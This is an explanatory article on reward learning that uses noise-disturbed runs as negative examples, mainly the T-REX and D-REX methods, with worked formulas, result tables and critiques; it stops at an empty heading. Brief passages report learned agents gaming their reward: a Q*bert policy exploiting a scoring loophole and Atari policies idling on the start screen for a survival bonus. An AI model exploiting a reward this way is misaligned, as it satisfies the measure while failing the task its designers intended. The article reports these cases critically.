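# Random noise as a source of negative examples for reward and preference learning

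## Why a reward learner needs bad examples

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers from examples what people want it to do. It replaces the hand-written score that most trial-and-error learning depends on. Such scores are hard to write because a robot rewarded for speed, for example, may move fast in a way nobody wanted. The examples are usually recordings of someone doing the task well. A program that has seen only good behaviour has no information about how bad the alternatives are, or which of them is worst. Recordings of bad behaviour are scarce because people rarely film their failures or let an expensive robot fail on purpose.

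Random noise is an easy source of bad examples. An engineer takes a way of acting that works fairly well, disturbs it at random, and labels the result as worse than the original. The disturbed run becomes a negative example, the worse side of a comparison used in training. The method's usefulness and its faults both depend on how the learner uses these comparisons.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

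HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that should run forward, is a standard test in the physics simulator MuJoCo. At every time step, the controlling program receives a state (the positions and speeds of the robot's parts) and outputs an action (the forces at its joints). A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A demonstration is also a trajectory. Each state in a trajectory earns a reward, and the total is the return. Many papers discount later rewards before adding them, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t with γ a little below 1. HalfCheetah also has a ground-truth reward, the task's real score, which mostly measures forward speed. Researchers hide it from the learner and use it only to judge the result.

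Behavioural cloning, one of two ways a learner can use demonstrations, is supervised learning of a policy. Each demonstrated state is an input, the action taken there is the correct answer, and training makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. The learned policy usually performs about as well as the demonstrator did on average. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) note in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that it can do slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are roughly random.

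Inverse reinforcement learning first looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations. It then runs reinforcement learning, which is optimisation by trial and error, to find a policy with a high return under that reward. This takes more work, but it has two possible benefits. The reward can carry over to situations that no demonstration covered. And if the demonstrator had the right goal but fell short of it, a learner that has recovered the goal can outperform the demonstrator.

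### What good demonstrations leave open

Suppose an expert makes the robot run at full speed. A reward for forward speed explains this, but a reward for holding the body at the expert's angle or moving the hind leg at the expert's rhythm may explain it equally well. In the extreme case, a constant reward also explains it, because every policy is then optimal, including the expert's.

The feasible set is the set of all rewards that explain a given behaviour. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat its size as the basic defect of the problem, because rewards that agree on the demonstrations can produce different policies elsewhere. The constant reward is also a practical nuisance, since a solver may return it depending on how the solver breaks ties, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse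 Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*.

An example in Brown, Goo and Niekum's paper shows that a reward can favor the right action and still be badly wrong. From a start state s0, action a leads to state s1, b to s2 and c to s3. Suppose the true rewards on arrival are 1 for s1, −100 for s2 and −1 for s3 (the numbers are only for illustration). For the robot, the three actions could be running, diving onto its head and standing still. The expert always chooses a. A learner that sees only this choice can infer a reward of 1 for s1 and 0 for the other two states. This reward fits the expert's choices perfectly because it makes a the best action, but it gives diving and standing still the same value when their true rewards differ by 99.

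The error does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changes so that action a ends in s2, all three actions are worth 0 under the learned reward, and the learner has no reason to prefer the standstill to the dive. A ranking of three trajectories, with s1 above s3 and s3 above s2, would have made the learned reward higher for s3 than for s2, and the learner would have chosen c.

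The example is older than the paper that made it known. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) devised it for *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, which a conference rejected in 2011 and which Castro posted almost unchanged eight years later, after Brown asked how to cite it. They explain that an expert who knows where the low rewards are avoids them, so the expert's behaviour does not reveal that part of the reward. They illustrate this on a grid of 16 by 16 cells in which even rows are clearly better than odd ones, but the optimal policy does not show it. A learner that received four ranks of policies, from the optimal one down to one that sought out the odd rows, recovered the preference for even rows. A standard algorithm that saw only the expert did not, and its policies performed at least 20 per cent worse. Castro's preamble concedes that the paper is not fit for review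 as it stands, and the plots behind the 20 per cent figure are missing, though the three-state argument does not depend on them.

### The ranking loss

To learn from a comparison, a program needs a number that measures how badly its current reward disagrees with the ranking. The usual choice is a ranking loss built on a formula that goes by the names Bradley–Terry and Luce–Shepard. Write Ĵ(τ) for the return that the learned reward assigns to trajectory τ. The model's probability that τ₂ is better than τ₁ is

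P = exp(Ĵ(τ₂)) / [exp(Ĵ(τ₁)) + exp(Ĵ(τ₂))]

and, if the label puts τ₂ above τ₁, the loss is −log P. Training adjusts the reward to make the sum of these losses over all labelled pairs small.

Suppose the robot gallops forward in run τ₂ and stumbles in run τ₁, and an untrained reward network gives the stumble a return of 2.0 and the gallop 1.5. Then P = 1/(1 + e^0.5), about 0.38, and the loss is about 0.97. Training raises the reward of states typical of the gallop and lowers the reward of states typical of the stumble. Once the gallop has a return of 2.0 and the stumble 1.5, P is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. When the gallop's return is 3 higher than the stumble's, P is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, so this pair has little further influence on training.

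The formula uses only the difference between the two returns. A constant reward gives two trajectories of equal length the same return, so P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 on every such pair. A single ranked pair is therefore enough to make the constant reward a poor solution. But if the better runs are also longer, for example because a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, a constant positive reward ranks them correctly even though it contains no information about walking.

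### T-REX

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) made this loss a standard tool for learning from poor demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. A person ranks a handful of trajectories from worst to best. T-REX cuts them into short pieces, 50 steps long for the robots, and draws 5,000 random pairs of pieces. Each piece gets its trajectory's rank. Some labels are therefore wrong, since a bad run can contain a good stretch, but the cutting turns nine trajectories into a usable training set and keeps the two pieces in each pair equal in length. Five neural networks learn the reward from these pairs, and reinforcement learning then optimises a policy against their average. For the robots, Brown and colleagues added a standard penalty on joint forces, which did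 not produce forward movement when they tried it alone.

The main experiments ranked demonstrations by their ground-truth returns, as a stand-in for a careful person's ranking. The demonstrations came from an agent that had barely begun to learn, with later stages including somewhat better runs. The table gives the distance each robot travelled. Like T-REX, the cloning method uses only states.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | Behavioural cloning |
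|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, stage 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 |
| Hopper, stage 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 |
| Ant, stage 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Ant, stage 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 |

An agent trained on HalfCheetah's ground-truth reward scored 199.1. T-REX reached most of that score from stage 3 and a quarter of it from stage 1. It clearly failed on Ant, the four-legged robot in the last row. The reward it learned there followed the true reward only loosely, and optimising it gave a policy far worse than the best demonstration. Results on Atari video games were also uneven. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games but scored zero in the eighth, Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. These results are the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate the method's typical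 performance.

Brown and colleagues also hired online workers to rank the Atari videos, and with these rankings T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Twelve demonstrations make 66 pairs, and the workers gave six judgements on each. That is a modest amount of work for a game that anyone can follow, but ranking takes more work when the trajectories are long or hard to tell apart, and there may be nobody to rank a collection of old recordings. D-REX, the successor method, is appealing because it doesn't need human rankings. It adds increasing amounts of noise to a cloned policy and ranks the resulting trajectories by noise level.

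### How much each comparison settles

For one family of rewards it is possible to say exactly what a ranked pair contributes. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists measurable facts about the state and w lists their weights. The return of a trajectory is then w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the total of each feature along it. A label that puts τ₂ above τ₁ amounts to the inequality

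w·(Φ(τ₂) − Φ(τ₁)) > 0.

Each ranked pair divides the space of possible reward weights along a plane through the origin and eliminates the weights on one side, leaving a half-space.

Suppose the reward has two features, metres run and seconds spent lying on the ground, with weights w₁ and w₂. Run A covers 12 metres with 3 seconds on the ground, run B covers 4 metres with 1 second, and run C covers 12 metres with 9 seconds. A person ranks A above B. The difference in features is (8, 2), so 8w₁ + 2w₂ > 0, which rules out half of all directions for w. The person then ranks A above C. The difference is (0, −6), so w₂ must be negative, meaning that time on the ground lowers the reward. Together the two labels imply that a metre gained is worth more than a quarter of the penalty for a second on the ground, and they leave about 21 per cent of the original directions. A third label that repeats the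 first comparison with similar runs would rule out almost none of the remaining directions.

Brown and colleagues define reward ambiguity as the volume of the weights that remain, with the length of w capped so that the volume is finite. They prove that a complete ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowledge of the optimal policy alone. They also estimate how fast ambiguity falls. If the cuts are random and each one halves what is left, k cuts leave 1/2^k of the wrong rewards, and removing x per cent of them takes

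k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100)).

The formula gives 3.3 cuts to remove 90 per cent of the ambiguity, 6.6 for 99 per cent, and just under 10 for 99.9 per cent. About seven random comparisons would therefore remove 99 per cent of the ambiguity.

This figure can overstate how much random cuts narrow down the reward. A reward close to the true one survives almost every cut, because a plane removes it only by falling into the narrow gap between the two. The derivation instead assumes that every cut is equally likely to remove every wrong reward. With two features, k cuts in uniformly random directions leave an average of exactly 1/(k + 1) of the disc, so seven cuts leave an eighth, while the formula gives less than a hundredth. With hundreds of features, random planes are nearly at right angles to one another and the halving is close to correct, but the remaining volume is a weaker guide to how close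 the surviving weights are to the true ones. After seven cuts in a space of 100 features, a typical surviving set of weights is still at an angle of about 87 degrees to the true one, so the two barely agree.

Real comparisons are not random cuts either. Brown and colleagues say sampling such cuts from the true reward is infeasible in practice, and they propose using noise to get a wide variety of ranked trajectories instead. How well that works depends on how varied the noisy trajectories are, since pairs that differ in the same features cut along the same plane.

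Kim and colleagues also object to the ranking loss itself. Their method uses a declared bound on how far each imperfect demonstrator can fall below the optimum. Each bound is a linear constraint on the reward, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible rewards but never enlarge it. They prove that a reward learned from a ranking loss can misjudge the optimal policy by a fixed amount, even on datasets where some mixture of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour. The ranking loss fits all pairs at once and need not satisfy each constraint. The proof shows that such datasets exist, but not how common they are. They left the ranking method out of their reported experiments because it did worse than the alternatives and needed an ordering that their demonstrators did not have.

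Kim and colleagues' method still needs an example of bad behaviour. Many rewards satisfy the constraints, including a constant reward, so they choose the one that puts the largest gap between the demonstrators and a policy known to be much worse. If no such policy is available, they suggest using one that acts uniformly at random. They tested the method on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the error of a standard method that fits the demonstrations without constraints stayed near 0.55. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) had already shown, in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that observing weaker experts alongside an optimal one narrows the set of feasible rewards.

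### Three meanings of noise

The literature uses "noise" for several largely unrelated things. In disturbed behaviour, random actions are added to a policy or a demonstration and make the trajectory worse, which provides the negative examples. Label noise consists of errors in judging trajectories, such as when an annotator picks the wrong one of two videos, and does not change the trajectories.

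The remaining use is the most confusing because it also disturbs actions at random, but does so to improve the training data for cloning. A cloned policy makes small errors. Each error takes the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, where the policy has less training data and makes more errors, so the errors compound. *DART*, short for Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), addresses this by adding random disturbances to the commands that reach the robot while a person demonstrates. The person has to steer back, so the recording includes recoveries. The learner copies the person's corrections and never treats the disturbed run as a negative example.

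DART tunes the amount of noise in rounds. It trains a policy on the demonstrations so far, measures how far that policy's actions stray from the person's, and sets the next round's disturbances to about that size. The demonstrations then pass through the states that the finished policy is likely to reach by mistake. With four people teaching a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62 per cent better on average than plain cloning. On a simulated humanoid, the disturbances lowered the demonstrator's return by only 5 per cent. That small loss is an advantage for DART, but disturbances that do so little harm would be of little use for producing negative examples.

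### Random trajectories in earlier work

Inverse reinforcement learning used random behaviour before anyone used it to build rankings. Maximum-entropy methods, introduced in 2008, assume that a demonstrator produces a trajectory τ with probability exp(J(τ))/Z, where J(τ) is the trajectory's return and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(J) over every possible trajectory. Nobody can compute that sum for a realistic robot, so programs estimate it from a sample. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) sampled uniformly random trajectories, while Kalakrishnan and colleagues (2013) used small local perturbations of the demonstrations.

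In both cases the random trajectories serve as negative examples, although they are sampled to estimate the sum Z. The demonstrations become more probable when their return rises or when Z falls, and Z falls when the sampled trajectories lose return. Brown and colleagues therefore describe the two methods as special cases of D-REX, with a single level of noise and a reward that is linear in known features. With a single level, the learner only compares demonstrations with disturbed runs. It gets no information about which of two disturbed runs is worse, so it cannot tell whether the standstill is worse than the dive.

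## Adding random actions to a cloned policy

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) also ranks the disturbed runs against one another. Brown and colleagues start from a few unranked demonstrations and aim for a policy that scores higher than the best of them. They assume that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour, and that a policy copied from them gets steadily worse as noise rises, until it acts at random at full noise.

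### The algorithm

Behavioural cloning first turns the demonstrations into a policy. Brown and colleagues tried the method on two MuJoCo robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, and on seven Atari games. They used one 1,000-step demonstration for each robot and ten demonstrations for each game. They generated the demonstrations with programs trained by reinforcement learning on the ground-truth reward, and stopped the training early, when the programs were much better than chance but well below their potential.

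The clone then runs in the simulator with random actions mixed in. An action for a robot with n motors is a list of n numbers between −1 and 1. At noise level ε the robot carries out

- the clone's action, with probability 1 − ε
- a uniformly random list from [−1, 1]ⁿ, with probability ε.

A random draw from an Atari game's |A| possible actions can land on the one the clone would have picked anyway, so the clone's choice has probability 1 − ε + ε/|A| and every other action has probability ε/|A|. With four actions and ε = 0.5, the clone's choice comes up 62.5 per cent of the time and each of the others 12.5 per cent.

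The robots ran at 20 noise levels, spaced evenly from 0 to 0.95, with 5 runs at each level. The games ran at 5 levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) with 20 runs at each.

A run with less noise counts as better than a run with more, and runs at the same noise level count as equal. The 100 runs for each game make 4,000 ranked pairs and the 100 runs for each robot make 4,750, compared with 66 in the human rankings for T-REX.

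D-REX trains its reward as T-REX does, with the same ranking loss. For each robot, Brown and colleagues trained three networks, each on 5,000 pairs of short trajectory segments, and averaged their outputs. For each game, they trained one network on 40,000 pairs. They then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), to train a new policy on the learned reward, for 1 million steps on a robot and 50 million frames in a game. The *D-REX Project Page* describes the method as modular, meaning that the techniques for imitating, adding noise, ranking and optimising can each be replaced.

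The learner infers a weight for each feature from how that feature changes with the noise level. As a robot's actions become more random, it spends more time on its back and moves forward more slowly, so the learned reward gives time on its back a negative weight and forward speed a positive one. A feature that is equally common at every noise level, such as the colour of the floor, gets a weight near zero. This works less well for features that the noise itself produces. Random forces make the joints jerk, so the reward may penalise jerky movement whether or not smoothness matters for the task.

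Kim and colleagues' objection to the ranking loss also applies to D-REX. Their counterexample, a problem with one state and three actions, carries over unchanged because D-REX differs from T-REX only in where the rankings come from.

### How many mistakes the noise adds

Brown and colleagues count wrong actions to support the assumption that noise makes a policy worse. Let T be the number of steps in a run and β the probability that the clone picks the best action. They assume that each state has exactly one best action, that β is the same in every state, and that the states in a run are independent.

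Suppose the clone would have picked the best action. The step then goes wrong only if a random draw replaces that action with a different one, which has probability ε(|A| − 1)/|A|. If the clone would have picked a wrong action, the step goes wrong either when there is no random draw, with probability 1 − ε, or when the draw misses the best action, again with probability ε(|A| − 1)/|A|. Weighting the two cases by β and 1 − β gives the probability of a wrong action:

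p(ε) = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|.

When there are many actions, (|A| − 1)/|A| is close to 1 and the formula simplifies to 1 − β(1 − ε). The expected number of wrong actions in a run is then

T(1 − β(1 − ε)).

For a run of 1,000 steps and a clone that is right 70 per cent of the time, the simplified formula gives 300 wrong actions at ε = 0, 650 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. The simplification matters when there are few actions. With four, the exact formula gives 300, 525 and 750, because a random draw is right a quarter of the time. The exact count rises with noise only if β is greater than 1/|A|, the success rate of guessing, so the labels make sense only if the clone is better than random.

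Brown and colleagues present the result as an ordering of returns, but their argument supports only an ordering of the number of mistakes. They assume that every mistake lowers the return equally, though one wrong step at the edge of a cliff can lower it more than a hundred on open ground. They also treat states as independent and so ignore how errors compound.

Their second argument does allow for compounding. It uses an earlier result on behavioural cloning in which J stands for a cost, so that lower is better:

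J(clone at noise ε) ≤ J(best policy) + T²(1 − β(1 − ε)).

The inequality is only an upper bound on the gap to the expert, so the gap need not grow with ε just because the right-hand side does. Brown and colleagues treat the growing bound as proof that the gap grows. The bound is also very loose. The earlier result assumes that each step costs at most 1, so a run of 1,000 steps can cost at most 1,000. With β = 0.7, the bound allows such a run an extra cost of 300,000 before any noise is added.

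Measurements are stronger evidence than either argument. Brown and colleagues ran the clones at increasing noise levels, and the average return in the nine tasks fell almost steadily to the level of random play. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), on learning from demonstrators of mixed skill, cautions that this pattern may not hold in more complex domains.

### When a learned policy must beat its demonstrator

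Brown and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for outperforming the demonstrator. It applies to any learned reward of the form R̂(s) = w·φ(s), whether or not noise produced the rankings, provided that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states, between the learned reward and the true one. Let Δ be the largest difference in any one feature total between the truly best policy and the policy that the learner ends up with. The learned policy is certain to beat the average demonstration if

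J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > Δ + 2δ/(1 − γ),

where J is the expected discounted return under the true reward and γ is the discount factor.

The right-hand side limits how far the learned policy can fall below the best policy. Part of the shortfall comes from the two policies collecting different amounts of each feature, and this part is at most Δ because the weights add up to at most 1. The rest comes from errors in the reward. An error of up to δ at every step adds up to at most δ/(1 − γ) over a discounted run, and the errors on the two policies' runs can have opposite signs, which gives the factor of 2. If the demonstrator falls below the best policy by more than this limit, the learned policy must be better than the demonstrator.

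If γ = 0.99 and the learned reward is never off by more than 0.01, the second term is 2. In a task that gives a reward of 1 per step, the best discounted return is 100. Improvement over a demonstrator with a return of 95 is then guaranteed as long as Δ is below 3, but for a demonstrator with a return of 99 there is no guarantee, whatever Δ is. Worse demonstrators are easier to beat, provided that the learned reward is accurate.

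Nobody can check the condition in advance because both δ and Δ depend on the true reward. Since δ covers every state, one badly misjudged state can void the guarantee, even if no training run came near it.

### Results on nine tasks

The table gives average ground-truth returns, so its HalfCheetah and Hopper figures cannot be compared with the distances in the T-REX table. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is a competing method that trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations.

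| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | −115.9 | 85.2 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,268.6 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 83.4 | 62.4 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 1,013.8 | 737.5 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 |
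| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 426.5 | 364.8 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, by 77 per cent on Hopper and 418 per cent on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah result is striking because the cloned policy averaged a return of −115.9, far below the one demonstration it had copied, yet the reward learned from its noisy runs trained a policy that ran well. The Hopper result is less secure because GAIL did better there and the D-REX policy's returns had a standard deviation of 1,574, so some runs were far worse than the average.

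Pong was the game where D-REX failed, losing most points while plain cloning won more than it lost. Maps of the learned Pong reward show that it responds to the ball and the paddles, but also to specks outside the playing field.

In Q*bert the policy found a known loophole that gives an almost unlimited number of points, so its score of 22,543.8 is weak evidence of how well it learned the intended game. Brown and colleagues report an average gain of 39 per cent over the best demonstration in the Atari games, excluding Q*bert. That average includes a fall of 168 per cent for Pong, where percentages mean little because scores can be negative. The other five games average a gain of about 81 per cent.

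These figures are also the best that Brown and colleagues got from three training runs, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). A user who trains once should expect worse results.

They also checked the learned reward directly on runs by agents that had trained for longer than the demonstrators. Predicted and true returns correlated fairly strongly in most tasks, even for runs better than anything in the training set. In Seaquest, the frame with the lowest predicted reward came just before a shark destroyed the player's submarine.

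### Staying alive and the worst run

In many Atari games, a player who survives longer scores more. In their Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through a function that keeps it positive, so a policy could collect more reward just by making the game last longer. To see how much of the result this explains, they trained a "live-long" agent whose only reward was 1 at every step. The table compares this agent with D-REX and gives the worst single run of the demonstrator and of the D-REX policy.

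| Game | D-REX average | Live-long average | Demonstrator's worst run | D-REX's worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,220 | 5,583.5 | 900 | 2,916 |
| Breakout | 94.7 | 68.9 | 17 | 62 |
| Enduro | 247.9 | 0 | 37 | 152 |
| Pong | −9.5 | −5.3 | −5 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 | 575 | 7,675 |
| Seaquest | 801 | 1 | 320 | 800 |
| Space Invaders | 1,122.5 | 624 | 190 | 575 |

D-REX did better than the live-long agent in every game but Pong. The difference was clearest in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can make the game last indefinitely by doing nothing, and the live-long agent scored almost no points. But the live-long agent also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so in half of the games where D-REX beat it, a reward with no information about the demonstrations would have been enough to do the same. Brown and colleagues did not run this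 control on the robots.

The lowest score among a policy's 20 test runs improved in six of the seven games. Brown and colleagues call this worst-case performance and relate it to safety, but it covers only those 20 runs. They did not search for starting positions or opponents that would make the policy fail.

### Corrections by hand

Noise alone was not enough to make the method work, and Brown and colleagues describe several corrections.

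The clone needed a little noise even to play its best, so the lowest noise level for the games is 0.02. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to release a new ball, and a clone that always takes its most likely action may never press it.

The learned reward also tended to include a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies stayed at the start screen to collect it. To prevent this, for each game Brown and colleagues recorded four runs of 500 steps in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below everything else. A person had to notice the fault and add these negative examples, because random noise did not supply them. The correction also assumes that doing nothing is worse than trying, and Brown and colleagues concede that the opposite may be true in very risky situations.

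For the robots, they discarded every pair whose noise levels were less than 0.3 apart, which removes 85 of the 190 possible pairs of levels. The formula for wrong actions helps to explain why this matters. For pieces of 50 steps, with β = 0.7 and many possible actions, the expected number of mistakes rises only from 32.5 at ε = 0.5 to 34.3 at ε = 0.55. The noisier piece would contain fewer mistakes in about a third of such pairs, compared with about 1 per cent when the levels are 0.3 apart. In tests on Hopper, Brown and colleagues found T-REX fairly robust until about 15 per cent of the trajectory pairs were in the wrong order.

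In each training pair for the games, the piece from the less noisy run could start no earlier than the piece from the noisier one. Otherwise a pair might rank the opening of a good game, before anything has happened, above the late stages of a mediocre game in which the player has already made progress. However, this rule builds in a preference for whatever comes later in a game.

That preference causes problems when progress can reverse. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) applied D-REX to capture-the-flag between teams of small boats. Suppose the boats lose at two high noise levels, and lose more heavily at the higher one. The matching rule can then rank the end of the lighter defeat above the start of the heavier one, where the score is still level. A reward that fits such pairs cannot fall below its starting value, even when the boats are losing badly.

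Crowley and colleagues compared whole games instead of pieces. They also removed every pair in which the supposedly better game had the lower score, and required the reward to end above its starting value in a won game and below it in a lost one. On simulated games, the returns from the learned reward followed the true score much more closely than those from D-REX. But their method requires the score and outcome of each game, which D-REX does not. They did not train a new policy on the reward, so how much the better fit would improve play is unclear.

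### Gaussian and time-correlated noise

D-REX either replaces an action completely or leaves it unchanged. Gaussian noise instead shifts every action by a small random amount drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, so the behaviour gets mildly worse but stays close to the original.

In *OVOGO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used Gaussian noise to shift the actions of a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. On a set of simulated two-armed tasks, success fell from 60.7 per cent to 56.1 with a shift of size 0.04 and to 49.4 with one of 0.08. They then used this ordering to train a critic, a network that estimates how much return an action will eventually bring. In successful episodes, the recorded action ranks above the small shift, the small shift above the large one, and the large one above a uniformly random action.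 In failed episodes, they kept only the comparison with the random action because there is little reason to think that shifting a failing action makes it worse.

Further training guided by a critic that learned from these rankings alone lowered the model's success rate to 55.9 per cent. The rate was 61.0 per cent with a critic that learned only from the real outcomes of episodes, and 68.2 per cent with one that learned from both. On a second set of tasks, rankings alone reduced success from 71.4 to 53.3 per cent, while rankings and outcomes together raised it to 78.4 per cent. In this setting, the noise labels were harmful alone but useful when added to real outcomes. The result does not transfer directly to D-REX, which ranks whole runs instead of single actions, but D-REX has no real outcomes to correct its labels.

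Yang and colleagues also had to limit the ranking loss. The standard form keeps pushing the two scores apart even after their order is right, although the data don't show how large the gap should be. They made this push weaken quickly once the order was right and stop at a gap of 1, the largest return possible in their tasks. Without these limits, the combined critic reached only 63.2 per cent on the first set of tasks.

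Neither uniform replacement nor independent Gaussian noise is much like a person making a mistake. Each step's disturbance is unrelated to the last, so the pushes partly cancel. The average of 50 independent errors is typically about a seventh the size of one of them, and a heavy robot arm smooths out much of what is left. Time-correlated noise keeps pushing in the same direction for a while. The usual choice is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which the disturbance u follows the rule

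u(next) = u − κuΔt + σ√Δt ξ,

where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise, σ sets its strength, Δt is the length of a step and κ is the rate at which u drifts back to zero.

Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, used this process to degrade expert policies for a simulated robot hand. With κ = 0.15 and steps of a tenth of a second, a push takes about 4.6 seconds to fade to half its size. They tuned σ for each of four tasks until the expert's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 14 and 19 per cent. The task with a bucket needed a σ of only 0.15, while two others needed 0.6, so the same amount of noise harms some tasks much more than others.

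They mixed the noisy runs with clean ones and trained a critic on whether each run succeeded, without labelling the noisy runs as worse. The critic therefore gives an independent check on whether noisy actions are worse. It scored a randomly chosen clean action above a randomly chosen noisy one in 85 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Most noisy actions were therefore worse, but a fair share were not, even in runs that usually failed.

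Tang and colleagues acknowledge that adding zero-mean noise to an expert's actions imitates only clumsy execution. It does not reproduce the way human operators hesitate, grasp an object twice or take a detour. Studies of different kinds of noise used different robots and tasks, so their figures do not show which kind makes the best negative examples.

### Where later methods put the noise

Noise can also be applied to decisions larger than a single movement. In Crowley and colleagues' capture-the-flag game, a person controls the boats with commands such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat". The clone learns to issue these commands, and the noise replaces a command with a random one. Commands were far easier to clone than steering actions. From the same 50 demonstrations, a clone of the commands won 99 of 100 simulated games against a standard opponent, while a clone of the steering actions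 won 2. The steering clone would have been a poor starting point for D-REX, since noise can do little further harm to a policy that already loses nearly every game.

Crowley and colleagues also played three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, winning one, losing one and drawing one. The boats ran the clone without added random actions, so these games tested the cloning step and not the reward. Crowley and colleagues started from D-REX partly because they distrusted its main successor, the method in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020), which fits a curve of fixed shape to the decline in performance.

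Running a policy with random actions added can damage a real robot. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) avoids this by running the noisy clone inside a network that predicts the robot's next state. The two runs in a pair start from the same state, so neither has an easier start. The method also ranks every human demonstration above every run of the clone. It initially trains the reward on these rankings.

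*PROF* (2025) uses noise to choose among several reward functions that a language model has written as code. The method adds noise to expert trajectories and takes a return threshold from the expert demonstrations. It scores each reward function by averaging the share of ordinary recorded trajectories whose return does not exceed the threshold and the share of noisy trajectories whose return is below it, then selects the function with the highest score. The method adds no noise to the last step of each trajectory because that step often records whether the task succeeded, and a random change there could make a failure look like a success.

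Other projects use noise to build collections of robot videos. *ROVER* (2025) inserts stretches of random actions into expert demonstrations at chosen moments, producing videos that range from nearly expert to fully random. It uses them to test how well vision-language models follow a robot's progress. *VLP* (2025) trains a model to judge videos against a written instruction. Its expert-level videos come from a scripted expert with some Gaussian noise added, and its worst videos come from uniformly random actions.

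### Ranking generated dances

The same method works outside control tasks, wherever a program produces a sequence step by step. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, applied it to dances that a neural network generates to music. Their clone learned from 952 recordings of human dancers. At each step it picks the next pose from a fixed set, and with probability ε a random pose replaces that choice. The five noise levels are the same as those used for Atari. The table shows how the noise changed the dances generated to the training music. Motion distance measures how far the movement statistics of the generated dances are from those of human dances, so lower is better.

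| Noise level ε | Motion distance | Beat alignment (higher is better) | Average learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13.94 | 0.2782 | 206.31 |
| 0.25 | 40.45 | 0.2501 | 127.68 |
| 0.50 | 48.59 | 0.2547 | 52.09 |
| 0.75 | 53.79 | 0.2451 | −20.24 |
| 1.00 | 57.18 | 0.2427 | −91.53 |

Motion got worse at every noise level. Beat alignment, which measures how well the movements fit the rhythm, fell overall but rose slightly between 0.25 and 0.5.

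Wang and colleagues then optimised the dance policy against the learned reward. On 40 pieces of unseen music, the motion distance fell from 28.62 to 26.25, a measure of variety rose from 6.27 to 7.96, and beat alignment barely changed, from 0.2220 to 0.2232. The new policy also performed a difficult street-dance move that is in the human recordings but the clone never produced. A hand-written reward for beat alignment and keeping the upper and lower body consistent did worse overall. It raised beat alignment to 0.2442, but a second measure of distance from human motion rose from 9.95 to 24.58.

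The reward model picked the less noisy of two dances about 97 per cent of the time, on both familiar and unfamiliar music. Wang and colleagues present it as a model of human preferences, but this accuracy measures agreement with the noise labels, not with anyone's taste. The table suggests that the two differ, since the learned return follows the amount of noise in a dance much more closely than the quality of the dancing. Most of the damage to the motion happens between ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.25, where the distance increases by 26.5. The next three steps add only 8.1, 5.2 and 3.4, yet the learned return falls by nearly the same amount at every step, between 71 and 79.

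## Measuring how fast performance falls as noise rises

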